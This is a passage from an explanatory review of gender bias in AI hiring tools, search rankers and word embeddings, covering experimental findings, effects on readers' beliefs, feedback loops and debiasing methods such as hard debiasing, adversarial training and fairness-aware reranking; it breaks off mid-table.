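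### What the model sees and what it has to decide

The studies also gave the models different amounts of information. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi described the two candidates only as equally qualified, so the prompt contained little besides the job and the candidates' genders. Rozado gave the models full CVs. Wang, Shen and Thaler found that instruction-following models applied an extra penalty to female candidates when a profile lacked work experience. So a bare prompt may bring out stereotypes that a detailed CV would outweigh. In the PNAS study, more detail about education and experience made the model-written CVs less stereotyped but did not remove the bias in scoring.

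In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture, to hiring prompts. Models that had shown little bias then favoured women and Black candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%.

When the models Rozado tested rated CVs one at a time instead of choosing between two, the advantage for women was negligible. A forced choice between two equal candidates magnifies any preference because the model has to pick one, so a model that scores women 0.1 points higher out of 10 might choose the woman nearly every time.

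The results differ again for salary advice. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) put 80,000 questions to four models about what salary a candidate should ask for, with only the name signalling gender. All four recommended higher salaries for men, by $1,594 to $15,915 depending on the model. A model could in principle rank a woman first for a job and then advise her to ask for a lower salary than a man.

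The way a prompt conveys gender can change a model's answer. When the PNAS team used names instead of stating the gender, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 showed the opposite tendency.

Most of Rozado's models also tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model chooses the woman 70% of the time when her CV comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The average is 55%, a mild preference for women. A study that always listed the woman first would find 70%, while one that always listed her second would find 40% and wrongly suggest that the model prefers men. Ranking systems that read several CVs together can make the same error in ordinary use, where it affects real applicants of either gender.

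*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) attributes some of the confusion to studies that test a single condition and rarely confirm that their method could detect a bias. The second problem is more serious, because a finding of no bias means little unless the same test detects a bias that the researchers have planted.

### The effect of safety training

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. This stage, often called alignment, commonly includes examples meant to discourage sexist and racist answers, and it could plausibly make the model overcorrect.

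Wang, Shen and Thaler tested the effect of alignment using ten pairs of models. Both models in each pair had the same design, but one was trained only to predict text, while the other was also aligned. Alignment raised the log discrimination ratio by 0.101, an increase of 396%. This works out to a rise in women's advantage from under 3% to a little over 13%.

Models without alignment are bad at this task. They barely responded to qualifications, so it is no surprise that they barely responded to gender. Alignment also increased the weight of every qualification, by between 235% and 352%, so gender gained only about 10% to 50% in importance relative to qualifications. Much of the 396% increase in gender's weight seems to come from the model responding more to candidates' profiles in general, and a smaller part from a special sensitivity to gender.

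It is also unclear which part of alignment is responsible. Wang, Shen and Thaler found mentions of gender in 5.8% of the safety examples used to align Olmo 3, a family of models with fully public training data. The obvious next experiment, which they did not run, would be to retrain the model without those examples.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the models that favoured women more also tended to favour Black candidates more, and GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the thirteen to favour either men or white candidates. This pattern is some indirect evidence of a common cause such as safety training, but other things the models share could also produce it, and thirteen models is a small sample.

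The same explanation might cover Wilson and Caliskan's results. The embedding models they tested were built from a version of Mistral-7B that had only learned to predict text, and the models' developers then trained them mainly to match related texts. If that training included little about fair treatment, nothing would have pushed the models to favour women or Black candidates. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. It matters for search because embedding models make the first selection of candidates from a large database.

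A model that has been told to be fair still needs to be tested. In the PNAS study, asking for gender neutrality had almost no effect, while telling the model to favour women raised their scores by more than 20%, regardless of occupation.

### How much comes from the training text?

Amazon's tool is the plainest case of bias from training text, if the anonymous accounts are accurate, but the text consisted of job applications.

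The PNAS results look most like the stereotypes in the Google News vectors. In both, an occupation's gender association follows the share of women who work in it. A model could have learned this pattern from news, other web pages or CVs posted online. It is reasonable to guess that ordinary text is the main source, but the researchers did not test this, because they changed the CVs and prompts and did not change the training text.

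The name swaps in Wilson and Caliskan's experiment show that names affected the ranking, but the effect could come from Mistral's original training text, the later matching examples or the frequency of the names. The general preference for women is the hardest result to explain by ordinary text. The matched pairs show that most of this preference appears only after alignment, and a model that copied the gender associations measured in news text would probably prefer men for many of the best-paid jobs.

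No hiring study described here isolates the effect of news articles. To attribute a rejected application to them, researchers would need an experiment that changes only the news articles in the model's training data.

### What the law requires

Wilson and Caliskan note that in the United States it is illegal to base a hiring decision on sex or race, among other characteristics, whether the preference is for women or for men. New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, also requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The European Union's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. Wang, Shen and Thaler point out that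 both laws focus on aggregate discrimination against protected groups. Carrasco Farré wants each occupation audited separately, because the tool in the invented example above would pass an audit of averages.

*AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) describes a Stanford-led study of assessments on the hiring platform pymetrics. Earlier audits had found no significant racial disparities in the aggregate results. The researchers compared selection rates position by position and calculated that about 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have advanced if Asian applicants had matched the selection rate of the most-selected group.

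## Do skewed search results change what people believe and write?

Most experiments on how skewed results affect people use image search. The researchers either created the skew by choosing the pictures or had people search Google themselves. None of the researchers traced a skew to word vectors, so their experiments measure its effect on viewers but not its cause.

### What viewers conclude from pictures

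Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked American crowd workers what percentage of the people in various occupations were women. Their guesses were good, and the true percentages accounted for about 72% of the variation. Two weeks later, the researchers showed each person image results for the same occupation, with a chosen balance of women and men, and asked them to guess again. On average, the images determined about 7% of the second guess. If the second guess is a weighted average of the first guess and the percentage of women in the images, someone who first guessed 30% and then saw results with 80% women would guess 33.5%.

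Pictures have more influence when people know nothing about a job. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed 130 Americans image results for four obscure trades, including peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a cutter of gemstones). They randomly chose whether men made up 90% or 50% of the people in the pictures for each trade. Before seeing the pictures, participants tended to think a man was more likely to do the job. Afterwards, participants named a woman in 31% of answers for the trades shown with 90% men, and in 58% for those shown with 50% men.

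Participants then chose between a male and a female applicant from photographs, and picked the woman about 24 percentage points more often for trades with balanced results. In a further experiment, results with 70% women made viewers favour women, so the effect can run in either direction. Some effect was to be expected, since the images in the results were almost the only evidence participants had about who makes wigs.

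Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, tested whether image search results change people's estimates of the share of women in parliament, a subject people know a little about. They showed 607 people in the United States and Britain a mock page of Google image results for at least 20 seconds. The page had either equal numbers of women and men or one woman for every nine men. Compared with the balanced page, the skewed one lowered estimates of women's share of seats by about 11 percentage points. Participants answered the same question before and after seeing the page, which could have revealed the study's purpose, but the effect was about the same (11.5 points) among 781 other Americans who were asked only afterwards.

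In the two later studies, the balanced and skewed results differed by 40 percentage points, which allows a rough comparison. The figure for Kay and colleagues is 7% of those 40 points, or 2.8 points.

| Study | Subject | Effect of 40 points more women in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | Occupations in general | Estimates about 3 points higher |
| Rohrbach and colleagues | Parliaments | Estimates 11 to 12 points higher |
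| Vlasceanu and Amodio | Obscure trades | 27 points more answers name a woman |

Search results seem to influence people most on subjects they know little about, although the three studies used different questions. In all three, people answered soon after seeing the pictures, so the effect may fade over time.

Rohrbach and colleagues also estimate that the lower guesses led people to rate women as slightly less electable, by 0.17 on a scale from −5 to 5. This link is less certain because the study randomly assigned which page people saw, but not how much their guesses changed.

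### Does news text have the same effect?

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to news search, in which 423 Americans used Google. People in one group each looked for pictures of 22 occupations in Google Images, people in another each looked for written descriptions of 22 occupations in Google News, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

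The image group's ratings were 0.06 further from neutral than the control group's. For the news group, the difference was only 0.001. The average rating for the occupation "model" was −0.32 in the news group and −0.62 in the image group.

A likely reason is that a written description can leave gender out, while a photograph of a person seldom does. The pictures participants chose were far more gendered than the texts. Even when both were gendered, pictures were associated with slightly stronger ratings (0.41 versus 0.35).

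News may still have a small effect, because the team's test rules out only differences of 0.11 or more, almost twice the effect of the pictures. Participants also picked one description per occupation from what Google News returned, and the team did not vary the ranking. A page of ten articles about engineers that all quote men might have a larger effect than a single description.

Three days later, the image group was also the only one with a stronger implicit association between men and science than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues treat this result as suggestive, because the Implicit Association Test gave less stable results than the direct question.

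### What users type and prefer

Users' own queries also reflect stereotypes. Kopeinik, Mara and colleagues (2023), in *Show me a "Male Nurse"!*, gave people in Britain short documents and asked for a query that would bring each one to the top of the results. When a document went against a stereotype, such as one about female chief executives, 86% of the queries included the gender. When it matched the stereotype, only 43% did. For stereotypically male subjects, men included the gender in only 28% of their queries, compared with 48% of women's queries.

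The gap between 86% and 43% is probably larger than usual, because the team used the eight documents that had shown the strongest tendency in a pilot study. In the pilot, which had fifteen documents and American participants, the figures were 81% and 62%. Naming an unusual feature is also a sensible way to find a particular document, so a user can type "male nurse" without being prejudiced against men in nursing. Another group first read a text about gender bias in search, but this made no difference overall.

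These habits could affect a ranker that learns from queries, as Mitra and colleagues' model did. Clicks could also affect rankings. Guilbeault explains in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article that when people click on pictures of female nurses, similar pictures become more likely to appear in later searches. The 2024 experiment did not measure this effect of clicks.

Kay and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to image results that showed more men for male-dominated occupations and more women for female-dominated ones. If users prefer stereotyped results, a search engine designed to satisfy them may show more of these results.

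The evidence for text is much weaker. Krieg and colleagues collected relevance ratings that showed no significant preference for stereotyped documents, and they say they cannot draw reliable conclusions. They also compared ten female and ten male judges on two of the queries and found no sign that the judge's gender mattered, but they could have detected only a very large difference with so few judges.

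### Do the results mirror real employment?

Most electricians are men, so a page of pictures that shows mostly men may be accurate. Such a page would improve viewers' estimates of how many electricians are men, and its influence would be hard to object to. The argument against the influence of search results depends on whether they match the real figures or exaggerate them.

Image search results exaggerate gender differences between occupations a little. Kay and colleagues compared the top 100 Google images for each of 45 occupations in July 2013 with US employment figures. In an occupation with 50% women, about 45% of the people pictured were women. They also found weaker evidence (p = 0.06) that the pictures exaggerated whichever gender was in the majority. In male-dominated occupations, both tendencies lower the share of women pictured. In female-dominated occupations, the tendencies roughly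 cancel, so the share is about right.

Guilbeault and colleagues found a similar gap in August 2020 across 685 occupations. When the results are converted to percentages, the average share of men was about 54% in the census figures and 57.5% in Google Images. They also scored the occupations with the Google News vectors, where the average was neutral and therefore less male than the workforce. The comparison with the vectors is less reliable because a cosine has no natural conversion into a percentage of workers. The team set the most female category to −1 and the most male to 1, though they report that other scalings gave similar results.

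Image search results for parliaments are closer to women's actual share of seats. Rohrbach and colleagues searched for 84 legislative chambers in 56 countries. Women were 29% of the people in pictures of lower or single chambers and 28% for upper chambers, while they held 26.7% of parliamentary seats worldwide. Compared with their share of seats, women were underrepresented in the results for 20 chambers and overrepresented for 21, with no significant difference for the rest. For the US Senate, their share of the pictures was 5.8 points too low. The 11-point effect on viewers' estimates came from a page far more skewed than most real ones. If the effect is proportional to the skew, a gap the size of the Senate's would lower those estimates by less than 2 points.

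Employment cannot explain every skew. Vlasceanu and Amodio searched for the word "person" in 52 countries, using each country's main language. In Hungary and Turkey, about 90% of the people pictured were men, although about half of all people are women. The share of men was higher in countries with more gender inequality, and inequality accounted for about a quarter of the variation. This correlation does not show how inequality gets into the results, and countries differ in many other ways.

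Image results can also show the right proportion of men and women and still misrepresent them. Kay and colleagues noticed that many pictures of female construction workers were sexualised caricatures. Across occupations, crowd workers rated people of the occupation's majority gender as more professional and competent, which could reflect the pictures or the raters' own stereotypes. According to Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online*, an analysis of 1.4 million online images found that women are shown as younger than men across occupations.

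AI image generators seem to exaggerate gender stereotypes more than image search does. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), 93% of the pictures for male-dominated occupations showed men, compared with 68% for occupations without a strong stereotype and 22.5% for female-dominated ones. The models showed more men than labour statistics would predict.

### The feedback argument

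Many researchers worry that search results and society reinforce each other. The argument has three premises:

1. Skewed results change what readers believe.
2. Those beliefs change what readers write.
3. The new text trains the next model, which makes the next results more skewed.

The first premise has good support for pictures, at least in the short term. For news text, Guilbeault and colleagues found no effect.

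The evidence is weakest that people's beliefs then affect what they write. Kopeinik and colleagues show that people's existing stereotypes affect the queries they type, but none of these studies changed people's beliefs with search results and then examined their writing. Researchers could easily test this by showing people skewed or balanced results about an occupation, asking them a day later to write a short news story about someone in that job, and comparing the pronouns.

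For the third premise, the experiments that swapped pronouns in training text show that the text a model is trained on changes its gender associations, but they did not test whether this changes rankings.

Even if all three premises are true, the skew need not keep growing. Suppose that results show 10 points fewer women than there are, that readers' beliefs shift by 7% of this error, and that new text and the next model copy the shift exactly. The next results are off by a further 0.7 points, the ones after that by another 0.05, and the total settles at

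10 / (1 − 0.07) = 10.8 points

If each round passed on half the error, the total would be 20 points. The total would grow without limit only if each round passed on all the error or more. The 7% effect comes from one page of pictures, and years of exposure could have a larger one.

### When the model writes the text

Language models can shorten the loop because they produce new text without first changing a reader's mind. An early comparison of human and AI-written news, *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023), found that human articles used male pronouns 1.71 times as often as female ones. The ratio was about 15% higher in text from Llama models and 3% higher in text from Mistral 7B, but 7.5% lower in text from Falcon 7B. This ratio measures male skew, which the PMI correction in word2vec would largely cancel if the roles given to men and women stayed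 the same.

Differences in how the text describes women and men are more of a concern. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) compared biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters written by humans and by AI. Both humans and AI described men more often as taking charge and women more often as helping others, but the largest differences were in AI text. Newer models' CVs in the 2026 hiring study showed a similar pattern. AI text is not always worse than human text, as Falcon 7B's pronouns showed, but *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) points out that people encounter the models' biases more often as AI-written text spreads online.

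Two experiments have tested part of the loop by feeding a model's text back to it, without a search engine or human readers. In Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, a small model, Gemma 2 2B, wrote new instructions based on existing ones, then more based on those, for three rounds. The share of instructions that leaned strongly male or female rose from 0.08 to 0.11 when the starting set had little bias, and fell from 0.27 to 0.20 when it had a lot.

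Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that bias moves towards a level typical of the model, which they propose is 0.11 to 0.13. Three rounds are too few to be sure, since 0.20 is still well above that range. The number of stereotyped pronoun-job pairs also rose in two of the three sets. The team never retrained the model, so they tested only whether its writing drifts.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, did retrain their model, a very small version of Qwen2.5. They first trained it on 27,752 human biographies. Then they had it write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the process five times. In one version of the experiment, the model completed the openings of human biographies. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after being shown three human examples. The gap score below is how much better the model recognised the occupations of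 one gender than of the other. The knowledge score is the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%.

| Round | Gap, completed openings | Knowledge | Gap, whole biographies | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
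| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

With completed openings, the gap grew by almost half. With whole biographies, it rose for two rounds and then fell almost to where it began. By then the model was doing no better than guessing on the knowledge test, so the fall may mean only that the model had become bad at recognising everyone's occupation. In both versions, the gap widened in the first round, before the knowledge score had fallen much, which supports the team's warning that bias can grow before other damage is obvious. But the human biographies had already raised the gap from 10.3 to 13.2, about as much as the first round of AI text did.

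The model also trained almost entirely on its own writing, whereas the web still contains a lot of text written by people. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier research in which keeping enough human text in the training data prevented or reduced the loss of general quality. If the same is true of gender bias, the loop would be weaker on the open web than in their experiment.

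## Can the stereotypes be removed without making search worse?

Researchers have tried to remove gender stereotypes in all four places they could intervene: the word vectors, the examples that train the ranker, the ranker itself and the finished list of results. Each intervention can reduce some measure of gender bias, often while making search slightly worse, but a better score doesn't always mean that the stereotype is gone.

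### Subtracting gender from the vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues published a remedy along with their findings. Their main method, hard debiasing, has three steps:

1. Find the gender direction g, as they did to measure bias.
2. Neutralise: subtract from every gender-neutral word its component along g, and rescale what remains to length 1.
3. Equalise: adjust pairs such as "she" and "he" so that the two words differ only along g and lie equally far to either side of neutral.

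The formula for neutralising a word w is

new w = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

In a simplified example with invented figures, each word's vector has only two numbers. The first is the word's component along g, which is positive for female, and the second represents everything else about the word.

| | Original | After neutralising | After equalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
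| she | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.71, 0.70) |
| he | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.71, 0.70) |
| Cosine of "nurse" and "she" | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Cosine of "nurse" and "he" | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Neutralising changes the lean of "nurse" from 0.6 to 0, but the word is then closer to "he" than to "she", because "he" has more in common with "nurse" apart from gender. Equalising corrects this by giving both pronouns the average of their second numbers, 0.70, and setting their leans to 0.71 and −0.71 so that each still has a length of 1.

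Removing the stereotypes requires someone to decide which words are neutral. The team used dictionary definitions to pick 218 gendered words, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million entries. They treated every other entry as neutral. Some words, such as "nursing", fit neither list because a single vector represents both a neutral use (the profession) and a gendered one (nursing a baby).

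Equalising also erases some useful differences. People grandfather a regulation and never grandmother one, and a language model needs that difference to predict text well. The team therefore offered a gentler method, soft debiasing, which looks for a transformation T of all the vectors that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(Tg)‖²

W contains all the word vectors, and N contains those of the gender-neutral words. The left-hand term measures how much the similarities between words have changed, and the right-hand term measures how much gender remains in the neutral words. A very large λ gives the same result as neutralising. At the team's λ of 0.2, soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes than hard debiasing.

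After hard debiasing, crowd workers judged 6% of the top 150 analogies to be stereotyped, down from 19%. Scores on three standard tests of word vectors barely changed (62.3 to 62.4, 54.5 to 54.1, and 57.0 both times). Appropriate pairs such as ovarian cancer and prostate cancer remained.

The method guarantees much of the drop to 6%, so the result is less impressive than it looks. After hard debiasing, "she" minus "he" lies entirely along g, and neutral words don't differ along g. A pair such as nurse and surgeon therefore gets an analogy score of zero, whatever other associations their vectors contain.

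The softball example is a better test because it involves no gendered words. Before debiasing, the five occupations that leaned furthest towards "softball" and away from "football" included "receptionist", "waitress" and "registered nurse". Afterwards, "infielder" and "major leaguer" moved into the top five, but "bookkeeper" only dropped from second place to fourth.

### What one direction leaves behind

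Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender pattern survives hard debiasing. They took the 500 words most strongly associated with women before debiasing and the 500 most strongly associated with men, and used a program to sort their debiased vectors into two groups by closeness alone. The groups matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words. In another test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words and used it to predict the original associations of 4,000 others.

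| Test | Original vectors | Debiased vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Words sorted into the group that matches their old leaning | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Old leaning predicted correctly by the classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Correlation of a word's old leaning with its share of male-leaning neighbours | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Random guessing would give 50% in the top two rows. A second debiasing method, which trains GloVe to confine gender to one number in each word's vector and then drops that number, did no better on most of these tests.

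Much of the stereotype remains after the gender direction is removed because that direction contributes only a small part of the cosine similarity between two words. Suppose "nurse" leans 0.30 towards female, "receptionist" leans 0.25, and their cosine is 0.50. The gender direction contributes only 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075. Subtracting it and rescaling the vectors leaves a cosine of 0.46, so "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist". The two jobs share many contexts besides pronouns, and those contexts affect the other 299 dimensions. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a program for screening CVs could learn to favour men from such associations even if it never used a gendered word.

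First names also kept their stereotyped associations after hard debiasing. When Gonen and Goldberg repeated WEAT with names, the associations were still significant for career and family, for maths and arts, and, only just, for science and arts (p = 0.047). So hard debiasing would not necessarily make John's and Mary's pages rank equally.

However, some of the remaining associations reflect ordinary meaning. The most gendered words included "bra" and "breastfeeding" on the female side and "burly" and "training camp" on the male side. Vectors that placed "bra" no closer to "breastfeeding" than to "training camp" would be useless for search. Bolukbasi and colleagues aimed to keep the associations among fashion words and among football words. The result for professions is more worrying because their neighbours are more likely to reflect a stereotype. The correlation between a profession's original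 leaning and its number of male-leaning neighbours fell only from 0.75 to 0.61.

Retraining the vectors may remove more than subtracting a direction does. In *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, Kenna (2021) trained vectors with a penalty for containing information about gender. A program could then sort only 66% of the most gendered words correctly, compared with 88.9% after hard debiasing. But the corpus was a single novella, *Metamorphosis*, with a vocabulary of 1,312 words, and Kenna did not test whether the vectors still captured meaning well. The method also needs the original text, so outsiders cannot apply it to the Google News vectors.

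### Searching with debiased vectors

Fabris and colleagues repeated their audit of news search with two altered sets of vectors, one hard-debiased and the other with the gender direction removed from every word, including "she" and "he". The table gives the percentage by which each ranker's GSR exceeded the perfect ranker's, measured with the Google News vectors.

| Ranker | Original vectors | Hard debiasing | Gender removed from every word |
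|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged Google News vectors | 84% | 62% | 62% |
| The same, with more weight on rare words | 77% | 55% | 54% |
| Averaged web vectors | 46% | 35% | 35% |
| DRMM | 28% | 25% | 26% |
| MatchPyramid | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Search quality hardly changed. The share of relevant articles among the first ten results moved by at most 2% for any ranker.

Removing gender from every word is the more informative test. The gender direction then contributes nothing to any score, yet the ranker that averages Google News vectors still exceeds the perfect ranker by 62%, so most of the excess must come from elsewhere. Some probably comes from associations in other directions, as Gonen and Goldberg's results suggest, and some from ordinary search errors. When Fabris and colleagues measured the results with the web vectors instead, removing gender reduced the excess by even less, from 62% to 53%.

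Debiasing changes the results of a few queries a lot, which average search quality doesn't show. Fabris and colleagues compared the order of each query's top 100 articles before and after debiasing. The more gendered the query, the more its results changed, with a correlation of 0.81. Most of the 249 queries are barely gendered, so removing gender hardly changes their results.

Suppose debiasing removed one relevant result from the top ten for each of the ten most gendered queries and left the other 239 queries unchanged. The average share of relevant results in the top ten would fall by only 0.004. A search engine could therefore get noticeably worse at "women in parliaments" while the average barely changed. Anyone who debiases vectors for search should check the gendered queries separately.

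### Changing the training examples

Researchers have also tried changing a neural ranker's training examples. Bigdeli and colleagues used a language model to write a query for each of the 8.8 million passages in the Bing collection for an experiment with balanced labels. A classifier labelled 298,389 of these queries female and 460,776 male. The team then matched each query of one gender with the query of the other gender whose relevant passage had the most similar mix of emotional and other psychological words, and added the pairs to the ordinary training data.

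The added pairs made the ranker slightly worse at finding relevant passages. This is usually measured by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, averaged over all queries. At the 25% mixing ratio the team chose, MRR fell by 2.5%, which was not statistically significant, and male skew fell by 18% on the 1,765 queries from the 2020 study of neural rankers. At a 35% ratio, MRR fell by 5.7%, a statistically significant drop.

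A simpler method changes only the irrelevant passages used to train the ranker, which are usually picked at random from BM25's results. In *A Light-weight Strategy for Restraining Gender Biases in Neural Rankers* (2022), Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues replaced up to 60% of them with the passages that contained the most gendered language. This reduced a BERT ranker's male skew by about a quarter on the 1,765 queries, and MRR on ordinary queries fell by 2.8%. Beyond 60%, the loss in search quality became significant.

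This method teaches the ranker to avoid gendered passages in general, which isn't the same as treating women and men equally. Suppose a page of ten results has six passages about men and four about women, a gap of two. If the ranker replaces half of each with neutral passages, three about men and two about women remain. The gap has halved, but men still have 60% of the gendered passages, and women have lost half their places.

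### Changing the ranker

Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021), in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, used adversarial training. A BERT ranker turns a query and a passage into one vector, and computes relevance from it. The researchers added a small second network that learns to predict from the same vector whether the text contains gendered words. They then adjusted BERT to make this quantity as small as possible:

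relevance loss − λ × gender loss

The relevance loss is high when the ranker estimates relevance badly, and the gender loss is high when the second network predicts badly. Training therefore pushes BERT towards vectors that contain information about relevance but not gender, and λ sets how strongly.

To measure the result, they chose 215 queries for which two researchers agreed that biased results would be a social problem, such as "how important is a governor?" Each passage gets a neutrality score:

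neutrality = 1 − |female share − 0.5| − |male share − 0.5|

The shares are fractions of the gendered words in the passage. A passage with six female words and four male ones scores 0.8, and one with several gendered words, all of the same gender, scores 0. A passage with no gendered words, or just one, counts as fully neutral. The score for a whole list gives more weight to passages near the top, and the best possible ordering of the candidates scores 1.

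In a small, four-layer BERT, the strongest version of adversarial training raised neutrality from 0.854 to 0.931. For the governor query, a version of this method moved a passage that calls the governor "he" from second place to eighth. But the strongest version also lowered NDCG, the measure of search quality used earlier for Bing results, by 22%, from 0.252 to 0.197. A milder version reached a neutrality of 0.900 with an NDCG of 0.258, achieving about 60% of the improvement without a measurable loss in search quality. With only 215 queries, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small loss.

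A random ordering of the candidates would score 0.948, higher than any of the rankers, so a ranker can become more neutral on this measure by getting worse at ranking. That may explain part of the strongest version's gain, but not the milder version's, since its search quality held up.

A finished ranker can also be adjusted while it is running. The Backpack model that Afzali and colleagues used stores several fixed vectors for each word, called senses, and adds them in proportions that depend on the context. To find the senses that carry gender, the team compared pairs such as "he" and "she" sense by sense. A sense separates the genders if its vectors for the two words point in nearly opposite directions. The team then halved the weight of the two most gender-sensitive senses. Rank Bias in the top ten fell from 0.064 to 0.053, below the 0.062 for BM25, while MRR fell from 0.334 to 0.325.

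The next table compares four methods on the same 1,765 queries. Male skew here is a version of Rank Bias that gives extra weight to the top of the list, so the Backpack figures differ slightly from those above.

| Method | Male skew before | Male skew after | Change in MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| More gendered passages among the wrong answers | 0.128 | 0.097 | −2.8% |
| Balanced pairs of queries | 0.072 | 0.059 | −2.5% |
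| Adversarial training | 0.076 | 0.064 | −14% |
| Halving two senses in Backpack | 0.064 | 0.056 | −2.7% |

Adversarial training does worst, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. Its row is for a tiny two-layer BERT, and its MRR is for the 1,765 queries, on which the method with gendered wrong answers also lost more MRR (6.5%). When Bigdeli and colleagues trained the same tiny model with balanced pairs, male skew fell by 38% and MRR by 9%, which is still a better trade-off than adversarial training achieved.

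The "before" figures for the two larger BERT rankers, 0.128 and 0.072, differ by more than any improvement in the table, even though both are for the same kind of model and the same queries. Training details evidently affect male skew as much as these remedies do, so it would be unwise to rely on a remedy tested on only one trained copy.

Because male skew and stereotypes are different things, none of these results shows whether stereotypes have weakened.

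Chen and colleagues tried steering, which also leaves the trained model unchanged. They averaged the difference between a ranker's internal values for the male and female versions of the same documents, multiplied it by a number between −5 and 5, and added the result while the ranker was processing a document. The effect depended on where they added it:

- In the input embeddings of the gendered words, the gap between male and female versions shrank towards zero, whether the number was positive or negative.
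- In the attention heads that carry the gender signal, the gap moved in a chosen direction. In one of the models, a setting of 5 favoured the female versions and −5 the male ones.

Opposite changes to the embeddings had the same effect, which is suspicious. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the added values may simply act as noise that masks the gendered word. Adding random values of the same size would test this. Steering the attention heads gives more control, but the same heads also help to match words. The experiment, which used 100 documents, showed that steering can move the gender signal, but it did not measure the effect on search quality.

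### Reordering the finished list

A search engine can also reorder its results without changing the model. This works even when nobody can inspect or retrain the model, and it is the only approach here with a large published deployment. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn did it for recruiters who search for candidates.

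The method needs a target share for each group. If the target for women is p, the top k results should include at least p × k women, rounded down, for every k. The simplest version fills the list from the top:

1. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, take that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate.
2. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum, which is the same product rounded up.

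In an invented example with a target of 40% women, the men score 0.95, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.90, and the women score 0.91 and 0.89.

| Position | By score alone | Reordered | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 | Highest score |
| 2 | Man, 0.93 | Man, 0.93 | Highest score |
| 3 | Man, 0.92 | Woman, 0.91 | The top 3 needs 1 woman |
| 4 | Woman, 0.91 | Man, 0.92 | Highest score |
| 5 | Man, 0.90 | Woman, 0.89 | The top 5 needs 2 women |

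Scores drop by 0.01 at two of the positions. The drop would be much larger if the best women scored far below the best men.

LinkedIn compared the reordered results with the old ones in a live experiment. The number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, with no statistically significant change in the company's business measures. LinkedIn then introduced the method for all users of its Recruiter product. This is good evidence that reordering can work in a real search engine without annoying its users. It is weaker evidence of an effect on hiring, because a more representative list doesn't guarantee that recruiters contact or hire more women.

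Reordering requires the search engine to know each candidate's gender, and an employer in the United States would have to reconcile that use of gender with the ban on hiring by sex. Reordering also can't add a woman whom the first stage didn't retrieve. It is harder to apply to news articles, since an article may mention several people or none.

### What should the list look like?

Each of these methods needs a goal, and researchers disagree about what it should be. Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that a male lean in "computer programmer" might be a useful statistic for some purposes, but they would still "err on the side of neutrality" because of the risk of amplifying stereotypes. Rekabsaz and colleagues apply a similar idea to search results. In their view, the results for a sensitive query should mention women and men equally or not at all.

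Another goal is for search results to match reality. Geyik and colleagues say that a target can come from a baseline population, a legal requirement or a voluntary commitment, and their worked example uses the make-up of the qualified candidates. For image search results, the equivalent would be the share of women among people who do the job.

A third is equal exposure, which concerns how much attention people or groups get from readers. The different goals can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose that 90 women and 10 men, all equally qualified, are competing for ten places on a list of nurses:

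| Goal | Women listed | Men listed | Chance for each woman | Chance for each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the candidates | 9 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
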